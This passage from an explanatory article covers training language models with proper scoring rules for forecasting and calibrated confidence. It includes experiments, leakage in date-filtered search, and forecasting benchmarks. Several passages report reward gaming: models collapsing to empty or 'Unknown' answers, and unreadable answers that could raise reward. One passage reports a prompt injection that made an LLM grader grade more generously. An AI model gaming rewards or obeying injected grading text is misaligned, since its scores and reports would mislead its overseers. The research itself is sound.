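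The study compared standard GRPO with three alternatives. Modified GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The study's version of ReMax doesn't either, and it subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group's average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preferences between answers instead of on the size of a reward. After training on 10,000 questions, ReMax was the most accurate of the four, with a Brier loss of 0.199 on test questions.

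With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. The model's reasoning put the chance at "extremely low, almost zero", and its forecast was 0.000. With modified GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Extreme forecasts can be right, since some events are nearly certain, but a forecast of exactly 0 for a merely unlikely event is a mistake.

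The model trained with modified GRPO instead gave some answers that switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or trailed off into fragments. For a second round of training, the researchers added about 100,000 automatically generated questions, along with guardrails that reduced the reward for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations. Gibberish became less common but didn't disappear, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. Because the researchers added the questions and guardrails at the same time, the comparison can't separate their effects.

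The guardrails could also include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, though this would bring back a little of the grader's opinion, which outcome-based rewards were meant to remove. As long as the bonus doesn't depend on the reported probability, it doesn't change which probability is best to report. But if the scorer found confident explanations more convincing, the bonus would again reward exaggeration.

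These were the final results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small trained model was more accurate and better calibrated than o1, a much larger model. The market did much better than both. In a simulation with one-share bets on every question, the ReMax forecasts still made $52 on stakes of $433, nearly all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. The model evidently had some information that those prices didn't reflect. These results describe the models of early 2025, and o1 is now several generations old. The comparison therefore shows what training added to a small model, not how such a model would compare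 with today's best.

### Unreadable answers, clipping and the KL penalty

A scoring rule needs a probability, and sometimes the model doesn't give one. In training, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave unreadable answers a reward of −1, the same as for the worst possible forecast. In testing, they gave these answers a Brier loss of only 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%. The milder penalty would be risky in training. An honest forecaster never expects to lose more than 0.25, but an overconfident model might lose more on average, and it could then raise its reward by writing something unreadable.

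Ye and colleagues prove that format penalties don't change the best policy, as long as some policy can both forecast optimally and pass every format check. Such a policy is never penalized, so no policy can do better. But the penalties do change individual updates. Suppose three rollouts get rewards of −0.04, −0.09 and −0.16, and a fourth is unreadable and gets −1. The average is about −0.32, so all three readable rollouts have positive advantages, including the worst forecast. Until the model reliably produces readable answers, much of its training goes into learning the format.

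"Clipping" refers to two different precautions. One limits the probabilities, because the log score would otherwise give an infinite penalty for reporting 0 when the event happens. If developers move any report outside the range 0.001 to 0.999 to the nearest end, the rule stays proper, but it no longer rewards distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million. This loses the log score's main advantage for rare events.

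If they instead leave the report unchanged and apply a floor only to the probability it gave the actual outcome, the rule is no longer proper. In a counterexample from Ye and colleagues, the floor is 0.001 and the forecaster's credence is 0.0005. If the event happens, reports of 0.0005 and 0 get the same score because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, reporting 0 scores slightly better, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty that it won't. The expected gain is only about 0.0005, but it rewards the false certainty about rare events that the log score is supposed to prevent.

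The other kind of clipping limits how far a single update can change the probability of a piece of text. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the reports stayed well calibrated under both an ordinary limit and a very tight one.

Many developers also apply a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of a reference model, often the model as it was before training. The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it also discourages honest reports that differ from the reference model's. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the reference model's reports are spread around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a Brier reward and a penalty coefficient of 0.005, applied for simplicity only to the reported number, the best policy reports 0.76 on average, which retains a fifth of the reference model's average error.

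In practice the distortion may be small. Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and still got good calibration. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used 0.005 with GRPO, but they regularly reset the reference model to the current model, so the penalty slowed the model's changes without permanently tying it to its starting point.

### Five proper rules and five different forecasters

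The choice of rule can affect the result even when the algorithm preserves the incentive. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues compared five strictly proper rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the study with the question about tariffs on Indian imports. Each run started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and lasted 200 steps with eight rollouts per question. The 7,076 training questions were drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. The researchers left out the division and the KL penalty in every run. They changed only the scoring rule and the penalty for unreadable answers, which they matched to each rule's scale.

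Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from the beta family, which lets the designer choose which decision thresholds, like the picnicker's 30%, count most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to thresholds around 12.5%. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, which gets more than a thousand times as much as 10%.

The researchers sampled five forecasts for each of the 965 test questions. The table measures discrimination with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing therefore gives 0.5.

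| Training reward | Log score | Brier loss | ECE | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

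All five rules improved the model's Brier loss by a statistically significant amount. For comparison, always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved Yes, would have given a loss of 0.204. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* also reports that fine-tuning the same model raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where giving every question one fixed probability scores 22.3.

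Beta(8,8) had clearly the worst calibration, probably because most of the events didn't happen, so good forecasts were often low, and this rule gives nearly the same score to forecasts of 5% and 10%. The other four rules reached similar overall accuracy in different ways.

To find out how, the researchers estimated three sources of error. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and *noise* is the part that doesn't. The next table shows how much a change in each reduced the Brier loss, as a percentage of the untrained model's loss. A negative number means the change increased the loss.

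| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

With either rule, most of the improvement came from removing bias. For the rest, the log-trained model improved mainly by making more consistent forecasts, while the Brier-trained model improved mainly by picking up more of what distinguishes events that happen from those that don't. This breakdown comes from a statistical model of the forecasts, and its totals differ from the observed improvements by one or two percentage points.

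The difference could matter to a user. Low noise benefits someone who acts on a single forecast, but someone who can get several can take the median, which removes much of the noise, and so should care more about information. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's loss from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance could explain some of the differences. The researchers therefore repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each. The Brier-trained models lost their advantage in discrimination, with an average AUC of 0.7395 for both rules, and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier loss, 0.1651 against 0.1662, so the ranking of those two rules in the first table is not reliable. However, the Brier-trained models again had more information,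 and the log-trained models again had less bias and noise.

It is harder to say whether the scoring rule caused this directly, because the models wrote answers of very different lengths. Answers under Beta(8,8) had about seven times as many tokens as those under the spherical score, so the runs used different amounts of computing. The two models with the longest answers also had the largest gains in information. Perhaps the rules led to different amounts of reasoning, and the extra reasoning found the information. The researchers also used the same training settings for every rule, which may have suited some rules better than others.

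None of this contradicts the theorem that all five rules reward the true probability most. The theorem describes the end point of perfect training, and 200 steps on a few thousand questions stop well short of that. Until training reaches that point, each rule pushes hardest against the errors it penalises most. Log-score training, for instance, pushes much harder against mistakes about unlikely events than Brier training does. Adding another reward can widen the differences between rules. When a model also gets a bonus for choosing the right answer, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the log score can make a less likely answer earn more reward than a more likely one, while the Brier score never does.

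## Scoring confidence in answers and scoring written reports

The forecasting models in the last section only had to give a probability. In mathematics or trivia, a model also has to choose an answer, which developers can check at once if they already know the right one. They usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so a model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so there is no penalty for claiming to be 99% sure of a guess.

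Some developers give partial credit for declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.5, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. This discourages wild guesses, but it only teaches the model to judge whether that chance is above or below 50%.

### Adding the Brier score to the usual reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* keeps the usual reward and subtracts the Brier loss on the model's stated confidence, a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

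c − (q − c)².

A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one given with full confidence earns −1.

One might worry that a model could do well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which would be perfectly calibrated. To see why this doesn't pay, let p be the chance that the answer is correct. The stated confidence affects only the Brier term, so the best confidence to state is p. The expected Brier loss is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

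p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and one that is certainly wrong earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and a deliberately wrong answer would score as well as one certain to be correct. When the researchers trained a model this way, it soon gave only empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

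The log score fails even with the reward for correctness. An answer with probability p of being right, given with an honest confidence of p, has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At a 20% chance of being right, this is about −0.30. An answer known to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0, so an honest attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

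The difference comes from the slope of the curve G from earlier. An honest model's expected reward is p + G(p), which must never fall as p rises. For the Brier score, G slopes downward by at most 1, so the added p is just enough to offset it. For the log score, G becomes infinitely steep near zero, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough. Limiting the stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 would make the slope finite, but the reward for a correct answer would have to be about 6.9 instead of 1.

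The researchers tested this with a guessing game. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. With the log score, it answered "−1" nearly every time and never got a prediction right. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, 34.4% of them correct, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The log score did not cause this collapse on a more realistic set of questions, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% under the Brier score.

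### Calibration inside and outside the training domain

Those questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the facts to answer with certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 examples and also tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

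| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained only on correctness gave confidence scores of 85–100% almost everywhere, so it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

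Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA came from ending this blanket overconfidence. The Brier loss fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored about 0.235. The trained model's confidence scores were only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.69 (guessing gives 0.5).

The researchers also asked the models to analyse their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Adding this instruction to the correctness-only model lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

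Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave similar results. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness reward, but RLCR had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). On other subjects, RLCR was slightly less accurate (50.9% against 52.5%) but better calibrated (ECE of 0.25 against 0.49). An ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the RLCR model often gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1.

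### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its accuracy was 40.0% when trained with the correctness reward and 32.8% when trained with RLCR.

The AIME result is weak evidence by itself, because that year's contest had only 30 problems and the gap is about two problems. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%, and RLCR did better on three of the five. The programming results support the claim more strongly, because RLCR was less accurate on all three tests, by 5.3 percentage points on one of them.

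Their theoretical argument starts with an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often correct. Making correct answers more likely also raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof leaves out the rise in accuracy. In their setup, with a squared calibration loss, an update toward correct answers raises accuracy at least as much as confidence, so the gap between them doesn't widen. So the proof doesn't establish a general conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration, although doing both together may still be difficult in practice.

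Their remedy, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the stated confidence. In the mathematics tests, it had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When the researchers stopped separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO's confidence reward is not proper. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that blends the group's success rate with whether this particular answer was correct. Suppose 60% of a group's answers are correct and the blend weights both parts equally. The target is then 0.8 for correct answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are correct does best by stating 0.8, although its chance of being correct is 0.6. DCPO's good calibration is therefore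 an experimental result that the theory of proper scoring rules doesn't guarantee.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also tried training the model for correctness first, then applying a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy was almost the same as with RLCR, but ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08 instead of 0.03. The two studies used different models, tasks and confidence rewards, so it isn't clear whether separating the rewards generally helps.

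### Several answers, each with a probability

A doctor with an uncertain diagnosis may need several possibilities rather than just the most likely one. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists of answers. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. In a list of three, an answer with probability p of being correct adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward if the model honestly states p as its confidence. This amount rises with p, so the expected reward is highest when the list contains the three most likely answers.

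On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be acceptable, the Qwen3-8B model trained to list several answers averaged 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three. A model trained to give one answer, sampled three times, averaged 0.65 and used more than twice as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. On programming problems, the list-trained model's first answer was correct 48% of the time, versus 27% for the single-answer model.

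Calibration was good on the medical data but poor on a hard version of HotpotQA, where the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. The model still tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these". The ECE for its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. The reward penalised these inflated totals, but in training the model rarely produced lower totals that would have received a higher reward.

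### Turning a written report into scored claims

A review of a mathematical proof might call the base case correct, point out a gap in the third step and praise the writing. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, found a way to score such text with an ordinary proper rule. They tested it in a course where students reviewed one another's homework and the instructor reviewed the same work. The method has five steps:

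1. A language model, which we can call the reader, summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment as a list of points, such as whether the base case is correct.
2. The reader records whether each instructor review agrees with each point.
3. The share of reviews that agree becomes the starting probability for that point.
4. The reader records whether a student's review agrees, disagrees or takes no view on each point.
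5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's entries with the instructor's, treating "no view" as a report of the starting probability.

The method assumes that a student either knows whether a point is true or knows nothing beyond the starting probability. This makes the scoring simple. Suppose one submission in five has a gap in its third step. A V-shaped rule defined by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, gives these scores:

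| Student's review | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a gap | 1 | 0.375 |
| Denies a gap | 0 | 0.625 |
| Takes no view | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework expects a score of 0.5 whatever he writes, so he does no better by automatically praising it than by writing nothing. A student who has read it and knows the answer expects a score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

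If the reader makes no mistakes, this method is proper for the same reason as any other proper rule. Wu also shows that if the reader's errors in converting a review into probabilities average at most ε, and scores run from 0 to 1, a dishonest review can gain at most 2ε over an honest one. With agree-or-disagree entries, honesty is still the best strategy as long as the reader reverses a student's claims less than half the time and makes no mistakes in reading the instructor's.

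Another guarantee is that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect a higher score than he would get by writing "I don't know", however badly the reader performs. Even if he tricks the reader into recording the entries he wants, he doesn't know which ones match the instructor's review. Asking a language model directly for a grade gives no such protection. When Wu added text to student reviews instructing the model to grade more generously, average grades rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model had been warned about such tricks.

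### Where the grader's judgement returns

These guarantees cover honesty only as measured against the instructor's review, which is an opinion. As with the grader who was wrong about the bridge, a student who expects the instructor to miss a gap scores better by denying it. The reader also judges which points count, so an accurate remark on anything else receives no credit. In one version, the reader had instructions to treat an instructor's silence about a fault as a favourable verdict.

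Lu and colleagues deliberately built in the instructor's preferences by searching for the proper rule whose scores came closest to the instructor's own marks for the student reviews. The resulting scores correlated at 0.717 with those marks, compared with 0.294 for a simple average of V-shaped scores. The fitted rule gave more weight to correctness than to clarity. An instructor can therefore decide which points matter most without giving students a reason to misreport.

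A score can match human ratings well and still be unsafe to optimise. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared scores for peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A language model judge matched human ratings best, but texts could be rewritten to score higher without adding information. Their most robust alternative breaks a reference text into statements and uses a language model to check whether the candidate text supports each one. It then subtracts the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference, so generic remarks gain little.

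This score estimates how much information the candidate and reference share. Rewriting the candidate can't increase this shared information unless the writer learns something new about the task. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, even for manipulated text, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. This condition is hard to meet, because a manipulated text may be unlike the texts the language model judges reliably.

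Wu and Hartline suggest using textual scoring rules to train language models, but they did not test this. For a written forecast, real events could replace the instructor's review. A reader could extract the claim that a bridge is "likely" to open by 1 June, convert it to a probability and score it after that date. The model would then learn the reader's interpretation of "likely". If the reader took the word to mean 90%, a model with a credence of 70% would learn to avoid it, even if most people would have taken it to mean about 70%.

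## Training on questions the world has already answered

A developer who asked a model about the bridge today would have to wait until 1 June for a single reward, and training needs thousands. Most researchers therefore use events that are already over, as *Future-as-Label* did. This works because a language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and its weights contain no information about what happened afterwards.

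### Turning old news into questions

Turtel and colleagues used an automated pipeline that wrote each question from news published before the cutoff, so the wording couldn't reveal the outcome. A resolver then found the answer in later news.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) took 248,321 news articles and had a language model write three questions that each article answered, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answers were short phrases, mostly names of people and places, so a model couldn't guess right half the time, as it can with yes-or-no questions. After filtering, 52,183 of about 745,000 questions remained. The resulting dataset, OpenForesight, cost about $2,200 to make.

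A question written from the article that answers it may give the answer away. More than 40% of the questions selected from the articles contained the answer word for word, although the instructions were to avoid this, and another model had to rewrite or reject them. Some hints are harder to remove. For example, the Ukrainian question implies that somebody will be confirmed by that date.

### How the future leaks in

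Leakage occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches the forecaster. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks in the evidence from leaks in the weights, where the model's training text already included the outcome. Researchers can guard against leaks in the weights by using only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, but developers don't always publish that date. When Chandak and colleagues asked the Qwen3 models for their cutoffs, the answers were inconsistent, most often October 2023 or June 2024. To be safe, the researchers tested only on events after April 2025, when Qwen3's developers released the weights.

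Leaks in the evidence are harder to prevent, especially if the model can search the web. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They used Google's own date filter to find pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one of the pages contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, with 81% and 55%. (A language model rated the pages, and its ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample.)

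One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filter let through an article from 2016. The article was harmless, but the list of related stories beside it included one about a launch in December 2023. The filter also let through a missile database that dated from 2017 but had entries up to 2023. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, one result was a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and showed no war, which gave away the answer.

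To find out how much this matters, the researchers tested GPT-OSS-120B on 93 questions where the search had turned up the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier loss was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. With pages that contained strong clues or the answer itself, its loss was 0.108, which on its own would suggest an excellent forecaster. All 93 questions had a leak, so a typical test would overstate a model's skill by less.

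A leaked answer inflates the model's score, and in training it also affects what the model learns. A model that has just read the outcome is being honest when it reports 99%, and the scoring rule correctly rewards that report. But the model also learns to look for giveaways and to be confident, and questions about the real future contain no giveaways. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the ones that revealed their own answers, it got worse at forecasting.

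Most defences combine several filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a search engine's date filter, a language model that checks each result for leaks, data tools that stop at the cutoff, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. Ye and colleagues gave their model a search tool that does not open any article published after the forecast date. A date check still fails if the date on the page is wrong. One page in the Google results gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

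Using copies of pages saved at the time is safer. Chandak and colleagues used monthly news snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and gave the model nothing from the month before a question resolved. Searching a snapshot also avoids a ranking problem that filters can't fix. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google doesn't go back to its 2022 algorithm when a user asks for results from 2022. It may therefore give a high rank to stories that only later turned out to matter.

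### What the training improves

*Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, with the log score as the reward. It then tested the model on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

| Model | Brier loss, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier loss, pipeline | ECE, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
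| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model did better than an untrained one seven times its size. Before training, though, it was barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, so it had a lot of room to improve.

Turtel and colleagues don't report how much of the gain was in calibration and how much in discrimination, but splitting the Brier loss gives a rough estimate. Miscalibration adds the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. If that gap had been the same size for all forecasts, it would have added 0.218² = 0.048 to the untrained model's loss on the Metaculus questions and 0.104² = 0.011 to the trained model's. The difference of 0.037 is a little over half of the total improvement of 0.068.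 The real gaps must have varied, so this is only approximate, but the rest of the improvement suggests that the model also became better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Leakage probably doesn't explain these results, because an untrained model that had memorized the outcomes, or was given them in its articles, should have scored much better than 0.247. Leakage is still possible, since the study relied on publishers' own dates for its articles, and its test questions start in February 2025, two months before the release of Qwen3's weights.

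Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster from the smaller Qwen3-8B, using OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. For the open-ended questions, the model gave an answer and a confidence. They first tried the RLCR reward from the previous section, c − (q − c)², but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. This happened because an answer with probability p of being right earns only p² on average when the model states its confidence as p. At a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, hardly more than the model gets for answering "Unknown".

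They added another point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward to p + p², or 0.0525 for the same long shot. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so stating an honest confidence is still best. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time, and it was right more often.

A smaller training run on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy on 207 validation questions from 19.3% to 22.4% and the average RLCR score from −0.009 to 0.086. About half of the improvement in score was available without learning anything about the world, because the untrained model could have scored 0.193² = 0.037 by always stating a confidence of 19.3%. But the trained model also beat the 0.050 it would have scored by always stating 22.4%, which it could only have done by being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

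On the final test of 302 questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model fifteen times its size, and was right more often than Qwen3-235B. Its calibration also improved on general tests of factual knowledge and science. But on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B did much better than OpenForecaster.

The model's forecasts still contradicted each other after training improved its calibration. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and the researchers ran this check and nine others on questions about events up to 2028. Averaged over all ten checks, training reduced inconsistency by 15% on one measure and 4% on another according to the paper's detailed results, though its main text gives 44% and 19%. On the check that probabilities add up to 1, inconsistency rose by 46% and 37%. The reward scored each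 question separately, so it did nothing to discourage these contradictions.

### How much depends on the evidence

A forecaster can also improve by finding better information. In the Thinking Machines post mentioned earlier, Jeen, Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, describe testing this by training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward. Before training, Mantic's research agents researched each question and summarised what they found. The model also had tools for describing several scenarios for when an event might happen, which a program then used to calculate the chance that it would happen before the deadline.

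When the model had the research and the tools, training raised its score by the 7 points already mentioned, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. This put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Without the research and tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score the untrained model got with them. The research and tools together therefore raised the score more than training did, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the research from that of the tools.

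One weakness of the result is that research for the later training questions could have mentioned how some of the test questions turned out. The test questions came from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, while the training questions ran until December 2025. Models memorise facts slowly through reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts, so the effect is probably small, but a test set from after the training period would have ruled it out.

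The research for Mantic's model was finished before training started, and the model had no part in it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model research the questions itself. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, again with a Brier reward. For each question, the model could search the web up to three times, open pages and look up financial data before it gave a probability. Three filters removed later information, and the 265 test questions all resolved after the training questions.

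Training reduced the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. It also made the model finish with a forecast nearly always, up from 79% of the time. The model received a reward of 0.55 for giving no forecast, compared with 0.75 for a forecast of 50%.

The paper's main result is that the trained model beat four larger commercial models, with a Brier loss of 0.254 against 0.256 for the best of the four, Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so all five models did worse than a forecaster with no information. The market price scored 0.189.

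It isn't clear that the model learned to search better, either. It made fewer search attempts, 2.25 per question instead of 3.8, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as discipline. But when they ran the training with search switched off, the calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.103, a proportionally larger drop than with search on, so the improvement in calibration evidently doesn't depend on learning to search.

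In one transcript from a variant of the experiment, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The model searched for his 2024 campaign positions and noted that he might change his approach if elected. The leak filter blocked two pages it tried to open, one of them a Wikipedia article about Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. The model then gave a probability of 20%. There was no meeting, so it received a high reward for a forecast based on two-year-old news. Strict filters can keep out evidence that a good forecaster would use, and the model then learns to forecast without it.

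The market price was the most valuable piece of evidence. When Afifi and colleagues let the models look it up, every model's loss moved to between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own. Hiding the price raised the commercial models' loss by between 0.055 and 0.075, several times as much as any effect of training in the study.

### Where AI forecasters stand

Live tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier loss of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projects that AI will catch up in late 2026.

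Parity with superforecasters may have come slightly sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The main caveat is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026.

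Another complication with the market questions is that forecasters can see the market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the results with and without prices in *Do Your Own Research* suggest that the objection is serious.

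Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in FutureEval, where its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The margin had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The average bot was much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

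These rankings are weak evidence of what training with a scoring rule adds, because a system's rank also depends on its base model and its scaffolding, the software around the model that runs searches, collects evidence and combines forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gets forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number. Mantic beat most of the professional forecasters in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup with models it had not fine-tuned.

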